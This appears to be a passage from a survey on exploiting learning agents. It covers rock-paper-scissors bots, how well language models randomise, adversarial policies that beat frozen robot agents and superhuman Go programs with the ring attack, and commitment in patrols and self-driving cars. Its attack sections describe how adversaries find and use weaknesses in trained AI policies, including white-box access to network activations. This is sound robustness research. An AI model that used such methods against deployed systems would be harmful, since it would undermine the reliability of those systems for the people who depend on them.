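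Planning against a mean-based learner is difficult for the optimizer. Deng and colleagues treat the learner's running totals as a position that the optimizer moves with each choice, and they left open how to compute the best route. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) notes that a profitable route may pass through positions that she would never reach by repeating a commitment. She may also have to discover the learner's payoffs by watching its responses. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) describes games in which finding the best commitment takes exponentially many rounds against a particular mean-based learner, because she has to outweigh its whole history before she can see its response to something new. In the same games, she can find it efficiently against a learner with no swap regret, which is also safer from manipulation. *Leveraging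 Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026) considers an optimizer who gets advice about the learner's algorithm and so has less to discover.

Hartline notes that conditions stronger than low swap regret are necessary when players have private information or when each round consists of several moves. The buyer in the auction has private information because only it knows what the item is worth that day. When the item was worth 1/2, the buyer kept paying 1 until the end, although by round 800 it had learned to stop bidding when the item was worth 1/4. Braverman and colleagues construct a buyer that also has no regret relative to acting as it does when the item is worth less. The seller can earn essentially no more from this buyer than the best fixed price would bring.

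*Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* points out that a learner with a limited budget loses even the basic guarantee of low external regret against an arbitrary sequence of moves. The learner may spend early and run out of money before the best opportunities come, or save for opportunities that never come. It can still ensure low external regret against an opponent who never changes her policy.

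## Experiments on exploiting trained, human and programmed players

Most of the results so far concern opponents who already know a player's policy or learning rule. In practice, an opponent usually has to discover a weakness by playing, and may fail. Researchers have tried to find weaknesses this way in computer programs, people, language models and Go programs stronger than any human.

### Tournaments for programs

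Around 2000, the computer scientist Darse Billings ran two tournaments for programs that play rock-paper-scissors. Each match lasted 1,000 rounds. A program could use every earlier throw in the match, but not its opponent's identity. The competitors knew in advance that the field included some deliberately weak programs, so they had a reason not to throw uniformly at random. One of the weak programs always threw rock, another followed the digits of pi, and another threw whatever would have beaten its opponent's previous throw.

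Dan Egnor's Iocaine Powder won the first tournament. As Lanctot and colleagues describe it, the program runs several predictors at once. One guesses at random, and another counts how often the opponent has used each throw. The others, which use six different lengths of history, search the match for an earlier stretch that resembles the most recent rounds and predict that the opponent will do what she did then.

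Iocaine Powder also allows for an opponent who is predicting its throws. If one of its predictors predicts rock, the obvious reply is paper. An opponent who foresees the paper will throw scissors, so rock is also a candidate. An opponent who foresees the rock will throw paper, so scissors is a candidate too. One more step leads back to paper, so this reasoning gives three candidates. Three more come from running the predictor on the program's own throws, to work out what an opponent with the same predictor would do. Iocaine Powder tracks how well each candidate strategy would have done so far in the match and plays the best one.

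Andrzej Nagorko's Greenberg won the second tournament by adding more predictors and better methods for matching histories. Both winners choose the strategy with the best record, a form of follow the leader. An opponent with a copy of the code could presumably exploit that rule, but the other programs had access only to the throws.

### Learning agents against the programs

Lanctot and colleagues used these tournaments to build a benchmark of 43 programs, including both winners. The table shows each player's average result against all of them and its average loss to the program that beats it by the most, both in points per match.

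| Player | Average result | Worst loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Greenberg | 288 | 4 |
| PopRL, a deep learner trained on the 43 programs | 258 | 11 |
| Iocaine Powder | 255 | 5 |
| Chinchilla, a language model | 201 | 46 |
| Best no-regret learner | 165 | 16 |
| Q-learning, remembering 10 rounds | −1 | 9 |
| Q-learning, remembering 5 rounds | −90 | 406 |
| Q-learning, remembering 1 round | −531 | 995 |

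The Q-learning agents trained against another learner of the same kind and played the programs only afterwards. An agent that remembers one round has nine possible situations and a preferred throw in each, so the programs soon learn to predict its throws. The agent that remembers ten rounds lost very little, but this may be because it learned so little. It has about 3.5 billion possible situations and trained for at most a billion rounds, so it probably encountered most situations rarely or never and threw more or less at random in them.

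The no-regret learners adapt during each match. Those that ignored the previous round averaged between 48 and 67 points. Lanctot and colleagues then ran a separate learner for each of the nine possible outcomes of the previous round, which raised the average to between 165 and 178. The worst losses also rose, from at most 35 to between 48 and 91. Using the outcomes of the previous two rounds requires 81 learners, each with only about 12 rounds of experience in a match. This hardly changed the average, but the worst losses rose to between 100 and 155.

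A better design used a single learner that could also choose among six simple rules, such as copying the opponent's last throw or beating it. The table shows the best version. In every design, the learner with a guarantee against swap regret had the smallest worst loss, although in theory low external regret should be enough in a zero-sum game.

Chinchilla had no training for the game. The researchers gave it the throws so far and played whatever would beat the next throw it predicted as most likely. The largest version, with 70 billion parameters, lost to Greenberg by 40 points and to Iocaine Powder by 29, but it beat most of the weaker programs. The smallest version averaged 110 and had a worst loss of 323. None of the programs could run Chinchilla, so the largest version's worst loss of 46 is weak evidence of how it would do against a better-informed opponent. An opponent with a copy of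 the model could win every round, because the player doesn't randomize its moves.

PopRL spent part of its training against the 43 programs and the rest against another copy of itself, to discourage it from becoming exploitable. It did about as well as Iocaine Powder but not as well as Greenberg, even though it had trained against the programs used to test it. Another deep learner averaged about 220 points when it trained and played against the whole collection. It averaged 120 to 130 when it trained on 33 of the programs and played against the other ten, which suggests that only some of what it learned applied to unfamiliar opponents.

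The programs share habits, so a neural network trained on games among 30 of them could predict the throws of the remaining 13. It was correct 56% of the time when those 13 played each other, compared with 33% by chance. If its mistakes led to draws and losses equally often, a player using its predictions would gain about 0.34 points per round. This estimate assumes that the programs would not react to being exploited, but many of them would.

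The worst losses in the table are lower bounds on exploitability, because a weakness doesn't show up if none of the 43 programs exploits it. Lanctot and colleagues checked the programs by training learners against each one for millions of matches. The programs' worst losses averaged 420 points against these learners, compared with 316 against the other programs.

### How predictable people are

People also have habits in repeated play. According to *Exploring the Role of Theory of Mind in Human Decision Making* (2025), earlier studies found that players often repeat a throw that won and change one that lost. Lanctot and colleagues also cite players' habits of imitating their opponents' gestures and making choices that tend to move in cycles.

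Such habits can make a player lose points even if the player uses the three throws equally often. One program in the benchmark never repeats its previous throw and chooses evenly between the other two. After rock, for example, it throws paper or scissors, so an opponent who throws scissors wins half the time and draws the other half. Its throws are spread evenly over the match, but its worst loss was 497 points.

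Suppose a player always repeats a winning throw, switches evenly to one of the other two after a loss, and chooses at random after a draw. An opponent who makes the best reply each time wins every round after the player wins. After the player loses, she wins half the rounds and draws the rest. Over a long match she gains an average of 0.375 points per round. Real players follow the pattern only some of the time, so the gain against them would be smaller.

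Experimenters often test people against programs with known patterns. *Understanding Human Limits in Pattern Recognition* (2025) points out that success requires both finding a pattern in the opponent's throws and avoiding one in your own. To study the first skill, the paper uses a language-model agent as a stand-in for human reasoning. The agent writes hypotheses about the opponent's strategy, keeps the one that best explains the throws so far, and acts on it.

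When two people play each other, both adapt. *Toward an Origin of Human Randomness* (2026) examines whether this interaction makes people's play more random, using 36 pairings that each played three times. If one player starts to favour rock, the other may throw more paper, and the first may answer with more scissors, so no bias lasts long. A player's record against a passive opponent may therefore overstate how predictable they are against someone who exploits patterns.

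### Whether language models can randomise

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the software around it draws one according to those probabilities. A model could therefore toss a fair coin by giving "heads" and "tails" a probability of one half each, but models often favor some answers over others. When asked for a random number, the models tested in *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (2025) tended to choose 3 or 4 from the range 1 to 5, 5 or 7 from 1 to 10, and 37, 47 or 73 from 1 to 100. Large models were at least as biased as small ones.

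The bias depends on how the request is worded. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), GPT 5.1 split its coin tosses 54 to 46 when the request was in Chinese, but its tosses were heavily skewed in French and Spanish. Even with the 54–46 split, a player would lose an average of 0.08 points per round in matching pennies to an opponent who knew it. Many models chose four-digit PINs almost uniformly, so a model that is biased between two options may still choose well among 10,000.

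A player's choices can have the right overall frequencies and still be predictable if each choice depends on the last. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) criticises earlier tests that asked for many samples in a single response, because a model can balance the list using the items it has already written. The list may then have the right proportions even though an observer can predict the next item from the previous ones. To learn whether a model can make independent draws, a tester has to ask for each one separately.

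Some of the predictability comes from the later stages of training. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with aligned models, which are trained further to be useful assistants. Each model played 500 ten-round games of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that could read its probabilities. The aligned models did worse. They sometimes put more probability on a single throw than the base models ever did, and they tended to do so more after a win or a draw than after a loss. When a model gave rock a probability of 90%, the opponent threw paper, which gains at least 0.8 points per round on average. The test therefore measures how models fare against an opponent that knows their policy. An opponent that had to learn the policy from ten rounds of throws would do less well.

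A player also has to know which probabilities to use. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025), six language models played a tournament in which beating scissors with rock gains twice as much as the other wins. With this payoff, as shown earlier, a player should throw paper half the time, so a model that has only learned to play each move equally often, as in the ordinary game, would use the wrong probabilities.

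*Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) separates the choice of probabilities from the ability to carry them out. It uses versions of matching pennies in which the prizes differ. Suppose the first player earns 4 if both coins show heads, 1 if both show tails and nothing otherwise, while the second player earns 1 whenever the coins differ. In equilibrium the first player shows heads half the time, despite the larger prize for matching on heads, because the second player could exploit any other frequency. The second player adjusts to the larger prize by showing heads only a fifth of the time. A first player who always shows heads will soon face tails every time and earn nothing, instead of the equilibrium average of 0.8 per round.

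The models in the study played almost the same action every time. Their choice depended on their own prize and on the order of the actions in the instructions. When the researchers told them which probabilities to use, the models usually took the more likely action. Letting them reason first did not help. Showing them their past choices led them to alternate, fill quotas or stick to one action instead of drawing each action independently.

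With a randomising tool, every model could closely match the probabilities it was told to use. But the models had to choose their own probabilities in the game, and some stopped using the tool as their own prize rose. Human subjects in a 2001 experiment had responded to their own prizes in the same way. Even when a model had the tool, an opponent who had seen relatively few of its choices could earn more than the equilibrium payoff.

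### Opponents trained against a frozen player

In rock-paper-scissors, the only way to exploit a player is to predict its throws, but more complex tasks offer other ways. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) trained opponents to beat simulated robots in four contests, including a penalty shoot-out and sumo wrestling. The robots, or victims, had learned by self-play (practising against past versions of their opponents) for between 680 million and 1.36 billion time steps.

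Gleave and colleagues froze each victim's policy and trained a new opponent, called an adversary, against it, as Littman had done in his soccer game. They trained the adversary with PPO for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the victim's training. The adversary had no access to the inside of the victim's network and got a reward only at the end of each game, based on whether it had won.

The adversaries beat most of the victims reliably, without becoming good at the games. In the game You Shall Not Pass, a blocker tries to stop a runner from reaching a finish line. The adversarial blocker drops to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner then falls over, often without being touched.

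To find out why, Gleave and colleagues tested a masked runner. It had the same policy as the ordinary runner, but its input always showed the blocker at a typical starting position. The table gives the blocker's win rates.

| Blocker | Against the normal runner | Against the masked runner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal opponent | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | 1% |

A runner that cannot see the blocker does worse against a normal opponent but is almost completely protected from the adversary. If the adversary had won by getting in the way, this masked runner would have fallen too. The runner must therefore lose because of how its policy responds to seeing the adversary. The adversary also produced patterns of activity in the victim's network that were very unlikely in normal play.

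The pattern was clearest in You Shall Not Pass, but similar in the other contests. Adversaries had much less success in sumo between four-legged robots than between humanoid ones. The four-legged robot has fewer joints, so the adversary controls less of what the victim observes. This fits the explanation, though the two kinds of robot differ in other ways, such as how easily they fall over.

### Two kinds of weakness

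A player who throws rock too often loses because an opponent can predict their actions, whereas the runner loses because its policy chooses bad actions in positions that were rare in training. If the victim's policy is frozen, an attacker can find either weakness by trying different strategies against it for as long as she likes. Gleave and colleagues note that freezing is still standard practice for safety-critical systems, because developers want to deploy the system they tested.

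Randomising removes only the first weakness. The runner already drew its actions at random from a fixed distribution and still fell, and more randomness in its leg movements would hardly have kept it upright. It needs a policy that keeps running when the blocker is lying on the ground.

Access to a target's internals can help an attacker with both weaknesses. In *White-Box Adversarial Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Casper, Hadfield-Menell and Kreiman trained four kinds of attacker against 20 frozen targets in a simulated football game. The first saw only the game. At every step, the second also saw the target's action probabilities and its estimate of how well it was doing. The third saw the activity in the last layer of the target's network, and the fourth saw all of this information.

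All three kinds of attacker with inside information beat the one without. The two that saw the activity of the network's last layer did best, and after 5 million training steps they were as good as the attacker without access was after 50 million. The target computes both its actions and its estimate from that layer, so the experiment does not separate the two weaknesses. Casper and colleagues had also trained the targets to play more deterministically, so knowing the probabilities often meant knowing the next action. A target that chose its actions more randomly would be harder to predict, but an attacker could still see from its network how it interpreted the position.

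### Beating superhuman Go programs

The simulated robots were not especially skilled, so their weaknesses might have been due to poor training. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tried the same approach on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by self-play. Before each move, its neural network guides a search through possible continuations, and the size of this search is measured in visits. With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

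In Go, the players take turns and both see the whole board, so some deterministic policy is optimal even if the opponent knows it in full. Randomising among equally good moves could stop an opponent from replaying a recorded win, but it cannot fix errors in how a program evaluates positions.

The attackers could query KataGo's network on any position but could not read its weights. Their first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ends the game while the adversary is ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after using 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's training. Once KataGo had a simple rule against early passing, the adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

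Repeating the attack on the program with this rule produced a second adversary with a different method. It leads KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often drops only one move before the capture. Training this adversary took 14% as much computation as training KataGo. Against the original program, without the rule, it won 97% of games at 4,096 visits per move, 82% at a million and 72% at ten million, though the last two figures come from only 50 games each. More search therefore helps, but it is not a practical defence, because ten million visits take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware.

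The adversary that beats KataGo plays Go badly, and amateurs can beat it. KataGo beats those amateurs easily, so the three form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Self-play can miss this kind of weakness because it trains a program only against opponents that play much like it does.

The attack works without predicting an exact sequence of moves. A Go expert on the research team studied the adversary's games, then used its method without a computer's help to win more than 90% of his games against a highly ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving the program a nine-stone handicap, which would normally make a win impossible. Other people have used the method against other leading Go programs. The computer adversary was less successful against programs it hadn't trained against, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, but a player as weak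 as the adversary would ordinarily win none.

### Retraining the victim

A natural remedy is to train the victim against the adversary that beat it. In You Shall Not Pass, this cut the adversary's win rate to about 10%, but the victim lost its ability to play against normal opponents. When Gleave and colleagues trained it against both kinds of opponent, it kept most of that ability, although the normal opponent's win rate rose from just under 50% to 57%.

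They then froze the retrained runners and attacked again. The new adversaries won at least as often as the first one had, this time by lying flat on the ground and tripping the runner. Retraining had therefore stopped the sight of a fallen opponent from disrupting the runners, but it had not made them robust in general.

Training against many opponents should leave a policy with fewer exploitable weaknesses. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (Czempin and Gleave, 2022) tested this in two small games. In one of them, Laser Tag, players score by hitting each other with a beam. An attacker needed fewer than 15 million steps of training on average to beat a victim trained by self-play, and almost twice as many to beat one trained against 80 opponents. Training the second kind of victim took 81 times as much computation. The larger population mainly delayed the attack, since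 attackers that kept training eventually beat these victims too, on average.

The defence needed fewer opponents in the second game, Simple Push. Training against two was enough to protect the victim from attackers trained for as long as the victim, and adding more helped little. The attacks had worked in this game only after Czempin and Gleave added a channel for the players to send each other messages. The messages had no effect on the game, and a perfect player would have ignored them. The victims had not learned to ignore them, so an attacker could use the messages to confuse them.

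In December 2022, KataGo's developers responded to the ring attack by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions where the attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a version that used only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new versions, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different form of the same basic method.

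Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). For one defence, they retrained the program and the adversary in turn for nine rounds. For the other, they replaced KataGo's neural network, which processes the board mainly through local patterns, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They trained new adversaries against each defended program.

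| Defended program | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of retraining | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of retraining | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Different adversaries produced these results, so the rows do not show how one attack fares against more search. All of the adversaries except the one in the first row used some form of the ring attack. The first-row adversary induces KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, in a position where a rule then forbids it to recapture, even though KataGo's input marks the moves this rule forbids.

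The nine rounds of retraining made attacks harder. Each retrained program soon won more than 95% of games against the adversary it had trained on, and also beat earlier adversaries. The adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. But the variations that defeated the program look minor to a human player, who can defend against all of them in much the same way. The program seems to have learned to recognise particular kinds of ring without learning the general idea.

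Tseng and colleagues used the vision transformer to test whether KataGo's type of network caused the weakness. With enough search, it reached the level of top human players, but it still lost to an adversary adapted to it. The original adversary, which had never played a program of this type, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. The researchers therefore suspect that self-play training causes the weakness, though they do not rule out that a much deeper network would avoid it.

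Over the nine rounds in these experiments, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as retraining the program to resist them. Once the program was finished, however, a new attacker needed less than 5% of the program's total training computation to win most games at 512 visits. An attacker needs to find only one variation that the defender has not covered. These results date from 2024 and concern versions of KataGo up to May of that year.

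Tseng and colleagues suggest more efficient ways to generate attacks, so that a program can train on many more of them, and training methods that aim for an equilibrium instead of relying on plain self-play. They also suggest letting the victim update while someone is trying to exploit it. An attacker could then no longer practise against a fixed target, but she might still exploit the way the victim updates, as the optimizer does with a mean-based learner.

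## When being predictable is an advantage

In some games, a player earns more when the other side can predict its policy, unlike in most cases so far, where opponents used that knowledge against the player. The player earns most in these games by fixing its policy in advance and letting the other side see it. This commitment makes the player the leader in a Stackelberg game and the other side the follower.

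*On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) explains the advantage with a small game in which the leader chooses U or D and the follower chooses L or R. Each cell lists the leader's payoff first.

| | L | R |
| --- | --- | --- |
| U | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| D | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both choose at the same time, the leader should choose U, which earns 1 more than D whatever the follower does. The follower can work this out, so she chooses L and both earn 1. But if the leader visibly commits to D first, the follower's best reply is R, and the leader earns 2.

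The leader can do even better with a mixed policy. If it plays D with probability d, the follower earns 1 − d from L and d from R, so she chooses R once d exceeds 1/2. The leader then earns 3(1 − d) + 2d = 3 − d, so it wants to play D as rarely as it can while still getting the follower to choose R.

| Leader commits to | Follower's reply | Leader earns | Follower earns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
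| Always U | L | 1 | 1 |
| D 49% of the time | L | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| D 50% of the time | R, if she breaks the tie in the leader's favour | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| D 51% of the time | R | 2.49 | 0.51 |
| Always D | R | 2 | 1 |

The follower has to see the probabilities but not the draw. If the leader tossed a coin and then openly committed to the result, it would earn 1 half the time and 2 the other half. That averages 1.5, which is less than it gets from committing to D.

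The leader also has to be unable to change its mind. Conitzer points out that merely announcing D achieves nothing, because the leader would still earn 1 more by playing U, so the follower expects U and plays L. U looks better than D under every policy in the table, much as two-boxing always looks better in Newcomb's problem. An agent that learns the value of each action would therefore end up always playing U, if it settled on a policy at all.

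### When commitment cannot hurt

Committing to a single action can be a mistake, as committing to rock is in rock-paper-scissors. A leader who can commit to any mixed policy is in a better position. *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) proves that in finite two-player games, such a leader's possible payoffs, taken as a set, are at least as high as its equilibrium payoffs in the simultaneous game. The leader can have several possible payoffs because its payoff can depend on how the follower breaks ties. In generic games, which exclude special coincidences among the payoffs, the leader has only one possible payoff, according to their earlier working paper, *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (2004).

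The leader can commit to its part of any equilibrium of the simultaneous game, and the follower's part will still be a best response. If she breaks ties in the leader's favour, the leader earns at least its equilibrium payoff, and some other commitment may earn more. The leader has more outcomes to choose from because commitment requires only the follower to play a best response, whereas an equilibrium requires it of both players.

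The theorem also covers correlated equilibria, in which a mediator privately advises each player what to do and neither can gain by ignoring the advice. It does not cover a leader whose power to commit is restricted. *The Limits of Limited Commitment* shows that if a leader can commit only to certain sets of actions and then chooses freely within the set, it can, under some such restrictions, earn less than its lowest payoff from moving simultaneously.

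In a two-player zero-sum game, a player neither gains nor loses by committing to a maximin policy. By the minimax theorem, the player gets the value of the game whether it announces its policy first or both players move at once. The announcement gives the opponent no reason to play in a way that helps the player who made it.

Commitment helps in Conitzer's game because the two players' interests partly agree. Once the leader has committed to D, both prefer R to L. A leader who planned only for the worst case would instead always play U, the maximin policy, which guarantees a payoff of 1.

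### Patrols with public odds and secret routes

Suppose a coast guard has one boat and two targets, worth 3 and 1 to an attacker, and the boat always stops an attack on the target it is guarding. If it always guards the first, the attacker takes the second and gains 1. If it guards the first on three-quarters of days, chosen at random, the attacker gains 0.75 on average whichever target he attacks. The coast guard can let him know these odds. But if he also learns where the boat is each morning, he gains 1 on three-quarters of days and 3 on the rest, an average of 1.5.

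This game is zero-sum, so publishing the odds doesn't help the coast guard. It can help if patrolling lowers the coast guard's payoff and the attacker can stay home. Suppose there is one target, and the coast guard loses 1 for each day it patrols and 10 for each successful attack. The attacker gains 1 if he succeeds and loses 2 if he meets a patrol. He is then indifferent between attacking and staying home if the coast guard patrols on a third of days.

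In equilibrium without commitment, the coast guard patrols on a third of days and the attacker strikes on a tenth of days. The attacker has to strike sometimes, because otherwise the coast guard would save money by staying in port. The coast guard's average cost is 1 per day. If it commits to patrolling on slightly more than a third of days, the attacker stays at home and the cost falls to just over 1/3. The coast guard patrols about as often as before, but it saves money because the attacker knows it will keep patrolling even when nobody attacks.

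*PROTECT* (An, Shieh and colleagues, 2012) describes a real system of this kind, which the US Coast Guard began using in the Port of Boston in April 2011. The model treats the Coast Guard as the leader and assumes that attackers watch the patrols long enough to learn their probabilities. Risk analysts estimated the damage, injuries and deaths that an attack on each target would cause. The program lists the patrol routes that start and end at the base within a time limit, along with what the crew does in each area. It then computes a probability for each patrol and uses these probabilities to draw the schedule at random.

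PROTECT uses a quantal response model, in which the attacker chooses better targets more often but sometimes picks worse ones, instead of assuming perfect rationality. A parameter sets how rational the attacker is, from choosing at random to always choosing the best target. In simulations based on Boston, patrols designed for an intermediate value did better over the range the researchers considered plausible than patrols designed for a perfectly rational attacker. The advantage grew when crews did not follow the schedule exactly. Patrols designed for perfect rationality leave several targets equally attractive, so almost any departure from the schedule makes one of them more attractive than planned.

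The Coast Guard also evaluated the system in use. Before PROTECT, the number of patrols peaked on one day of the week and dropped on another, and the most valuable targets did not consistently get the most visits. Afterwards the weekly drop disappeared and visits to those targets became steady. A team playing the attackers judged that deterrence had improved. Crews also began to report illicit activity in the port, where none had been documented before, although the Coast Guard had added no boats or staff.

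The schedule data are good evidence that patrols became harder to predict. The evidence for deterrence is weaker, because there was no comparison port and the mock attackers had also given crews better guidance on how to patrol. An increase in reported activity could come from either the less predictable schedule or the better guidance.

Random schedules can also look wrong to the people who use them. One user noticed that the program had scheduled no patrol to start at 4 a.m. or 4 p.m. in 60 days and asked whether it was faulty. If all 24 hours are equally likely, 60 random start times will miss about two of them on average.

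### Cautious self-driving cars

A self-driving car that is known to give way has also made a commitment, but it doesn't benefit from it, because other drivers' best response is to go first. In principle, the car could discourage them by giving way less reliably. Suppose a driver gains 1 by cutting in if the car gives way and loses 10 if it does not. He cuts in only if the car gives way more than 10 times in 11, so a car that held its course a tenth of the time would deter him. But to keep this commitment, the car would have to risk a crash with anyone who cut in anyway, including drivers who had made a mistake or had never heard of the policy.

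Drivers say they would take advantage of cautious cars. Liu, Du and colleagues (2020) surveyed 998 drivers in China and South Korea for *Ready to bully automated vehicles on public roads?*, and the drivers reported a greater intention to bully automated vehicles than to bully other human drivers. Stated intentions may not match behaviour, so field data are better evidence.

In *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles*, Soni, Reddy and colleagues (2022) report a field test with 18 participants in a controlled environment in the Netherlands. Drivers accepted smaller gaps in front of a recognisable automated car and merged closer to it after overtaking. The car was a "Wizard of Oz" vehicle, secretly driven by a person. Soni and colleagues call the results a sign of potential exploitation.

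The largest comparison is Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou's *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026), which uses recordings from the cars of Waymo, a driverless taxi service. They found 706 cases in which a driver cut in front of the Waymo car and 3,172 in which a driver cut in front of another human driver nearby.

| | In front of the Waymo car | In front of a human driver |
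| --- | --- | --- |
| Median gap | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Median gap at similar speeds | 7.51 m | 9.25 m |
| Gaps under 10 m | 68.0% | 51.8% |
| Gaps under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |

Drivers cutting in front of the Waymo car left it about two metres less space on average than they left human drivers, but very small gaps were rarer. Alhuraish and colleagues offer two explanations, which may both be true. Some drivers may deliberately exploit a car that will not contest the gap. Others may have learned that it brakes smoothly and reliably, so that a shorter gap in front of it is no more dangerous. The cars cutting in were a median of 6.9 km/h faster than the Waymo, compared with 3.8 km/h when the car behind had a human driver. Alhuraish and colleagues count this as evidence of exploitation, but it is ambiguous at best, because a car that is faster than the one behind it is pulling away, which makes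 a short gap safer.

One recommendation is that self-driving cars allow for an extra two metres or more when a car in the next lane might cut in. This treats drivers' behaviour as fixed. If the self-driving cars left more space in front of them as a result, cutting in would become easier, and drivers might do it more often.

An operator can also make its cars less cautious. *About That Safety Thing* (2025), a blog post by Eschaton, quotes a press article that describes Waymo's cars as once the most polite on the road in San Francisco and now much more assertive. This is weak evidence, and it doesn't show how other drivers responded.

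### Deterring bullies by punishing them later

A safer approach is to punish a driver only after they cut in, and without risking a collision. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019) tested this in an online game in *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*. A participant and a simulated self-driving car approached a one-lane bridge from opposite ends, and the car that started closer had the right of way. Each participant played 20 rounds and received $0.13 per round, minus a cent for every two seconds they took to cross.

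In the control group, the self-driving car always backed off the bridge if the participant drove onto it. In the other group, the car behaved the same way until the participant forced it to give up its right of way. In the next round, it drove onto the bridge first and blocked it for about 18 seconds. If the participant respected its right of way in one round, the car cooperated in the next.

The punishment, called a Stackelberg punishment, is the policy that earns the car the most while holding a best-responding opponent to no more than a chosen amount, here $0.02. Without this cap, the car would do best by always crossing first, even when it had no right to. The harshest punishment would be to block the bridge indefinitely, but that would also stop the car from reaching its own destination. The cap allows a penalty between these extremes.

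In the simplified version of the game that the researchers solved, a participant earns about 12 cents by crossing first and 10 cents by waiting for the car to cross. Bullying the car therefore gains about 2 cents, but the punishment in the next round costs at least 8.

About 15% of participants in each group never bullied the car. Of those who bullied it at least once, all 16 in the control group did it again, compared with 17 of 31 in the punishment group. A difference this large would be very unlikely by chance (p = 0.0016). One participant in the punishment group wrote that they had made "a bit of extra cash" by bullying at first, but lost it in the next round.

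The car also honked when a participant bullied it and throughout each punishment round, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the horn from that of the punishment, though participants' comments were mostly about the punishment. The researchers found informally that without the horn, people did not understand why the car behaved differently.

The method depends on the car meeting the same driver again. On a real road that may never happen, so the threat would work only if other cars in the fleet could recognise a driver who had cut in, or if the penalty came within the same encounter. Blocking a road would also delay people who had done nothing wrong. Cooper and colleagues leave open how the punishment would work alongside a real car's safety systems.

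### What decides whether predictability helps

Whether being predictable helps depends largely on how far the two sides' interests conflict. In the Coordination Game, where both players earn 2 if they choose a and 1 if they choose b, a player who commits to a guarantees the better result for both. In rock-paper-scissors, the players' interests are directly opposed, so commitment cannot help and may hurt. Most driving falls between these cases. The 2025 paper *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* describes lane changes as a social dilemma because cooperation makes traffic safer overall but leaves cooperative drivers open to exploitation.

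Being predictable can be an advantage even when the other side has no interests. In loss-averse rock-paper-scissors, where the opponent copies the agent's policy, the agent does best by always making the same throw.

The agent's policy also has to change the other side's behavior in a way the agent wants. *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues, 2026) found that people in a driving simulator accelerated differently depending on whether an automated car yielded, refused to yield or adjusted to them. A manufacturer therefore has some control over how drivers respond once they have experienced its cars' policy, but the study doesn't establish which policy would produce the best response on real roads. Drivers also have to know which cars follow the policy. One study cited in the lane-changing paper found that people treated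 automated cars differently only when they could tell which cars were automated.

Finally, the other side has to believe the commitment, and a mixed policy is hard to verify by observation. In Conitzer's game, a follower can check that the leader plays D more than half the time by counting its past choices. If the true rate is 51%, the follower needs about 10,000 choices before the excess over half is twice the typical error in the count. If the rate is 60%, 100 are enough. Playing D 60% of the time instead of 51% therefore makes the commitment easier to check, but lowers the leader's payoff from 2.49 to 2.4 per round.

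Even a single action can be hard to commit to if the follower may misread it, as the economist Kyle Bagwell pointed out in 1995. Suppose the leader chooses once and the follower sees the choice correctly 99% of the time. If the follower were certain that the leader would choose D, she would dismiss an apparent U as a misreading and still play R, so the leader could gain by choosing U. The only equilibrium without randomising is therefore U and L, the same outcome as if the follower had seen nothing. In another equilibrium, the leader chooses D 99% of the time and the follower answers an apparent U with L about half the time. The leader then earns about 1.99, so a small chance of error need not lower the leader's payoff much if both players expect this equilibrium.

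Publishing a program's code provides stronger evidence of a commitment than a promise or a short record of behaviour. The code shows what the current version will do, but a developer who can replace it overnight can still abandon the commitment. If the agent continues to learn, it can abandon the commitment without the developer doing anything, because it will keep finding that U earns more than D.

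## Planning against environments the agent cannot model

An agent that doesn't know how its environment reacts can try to learn the reaction like any other fact. A Bayesian agent starts with a set of hypotheses, each a full description of how the environment might behave, and a prior, which gives each hypothesis a probability. After every observation, it raises the probabilities of the hypotheses that predicted the observation best. It chooses its actions by averaging over all the hypotheses, weighted by their probabilities. If the true environment is among the hypotheses, an assumption called realizability, the agent's predictions become accurate with experience.

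Some opponents that react to the agent are easy to include among its hypotheses. For example, "she throws whatever beats my previous throw" is a short hypothesis, and a few rounds are enough to confirm it. But it may be impossible to include an opponent who runs the agent's own program.

### An environment that runs the agent

Suppose a deterministic agent plays matching pennies and wins a round when the two coins match. In each round, the opponent runs a copy of the agent on the history so far to predict which side the agent will show, then shows the other side, so the agent loses every round.

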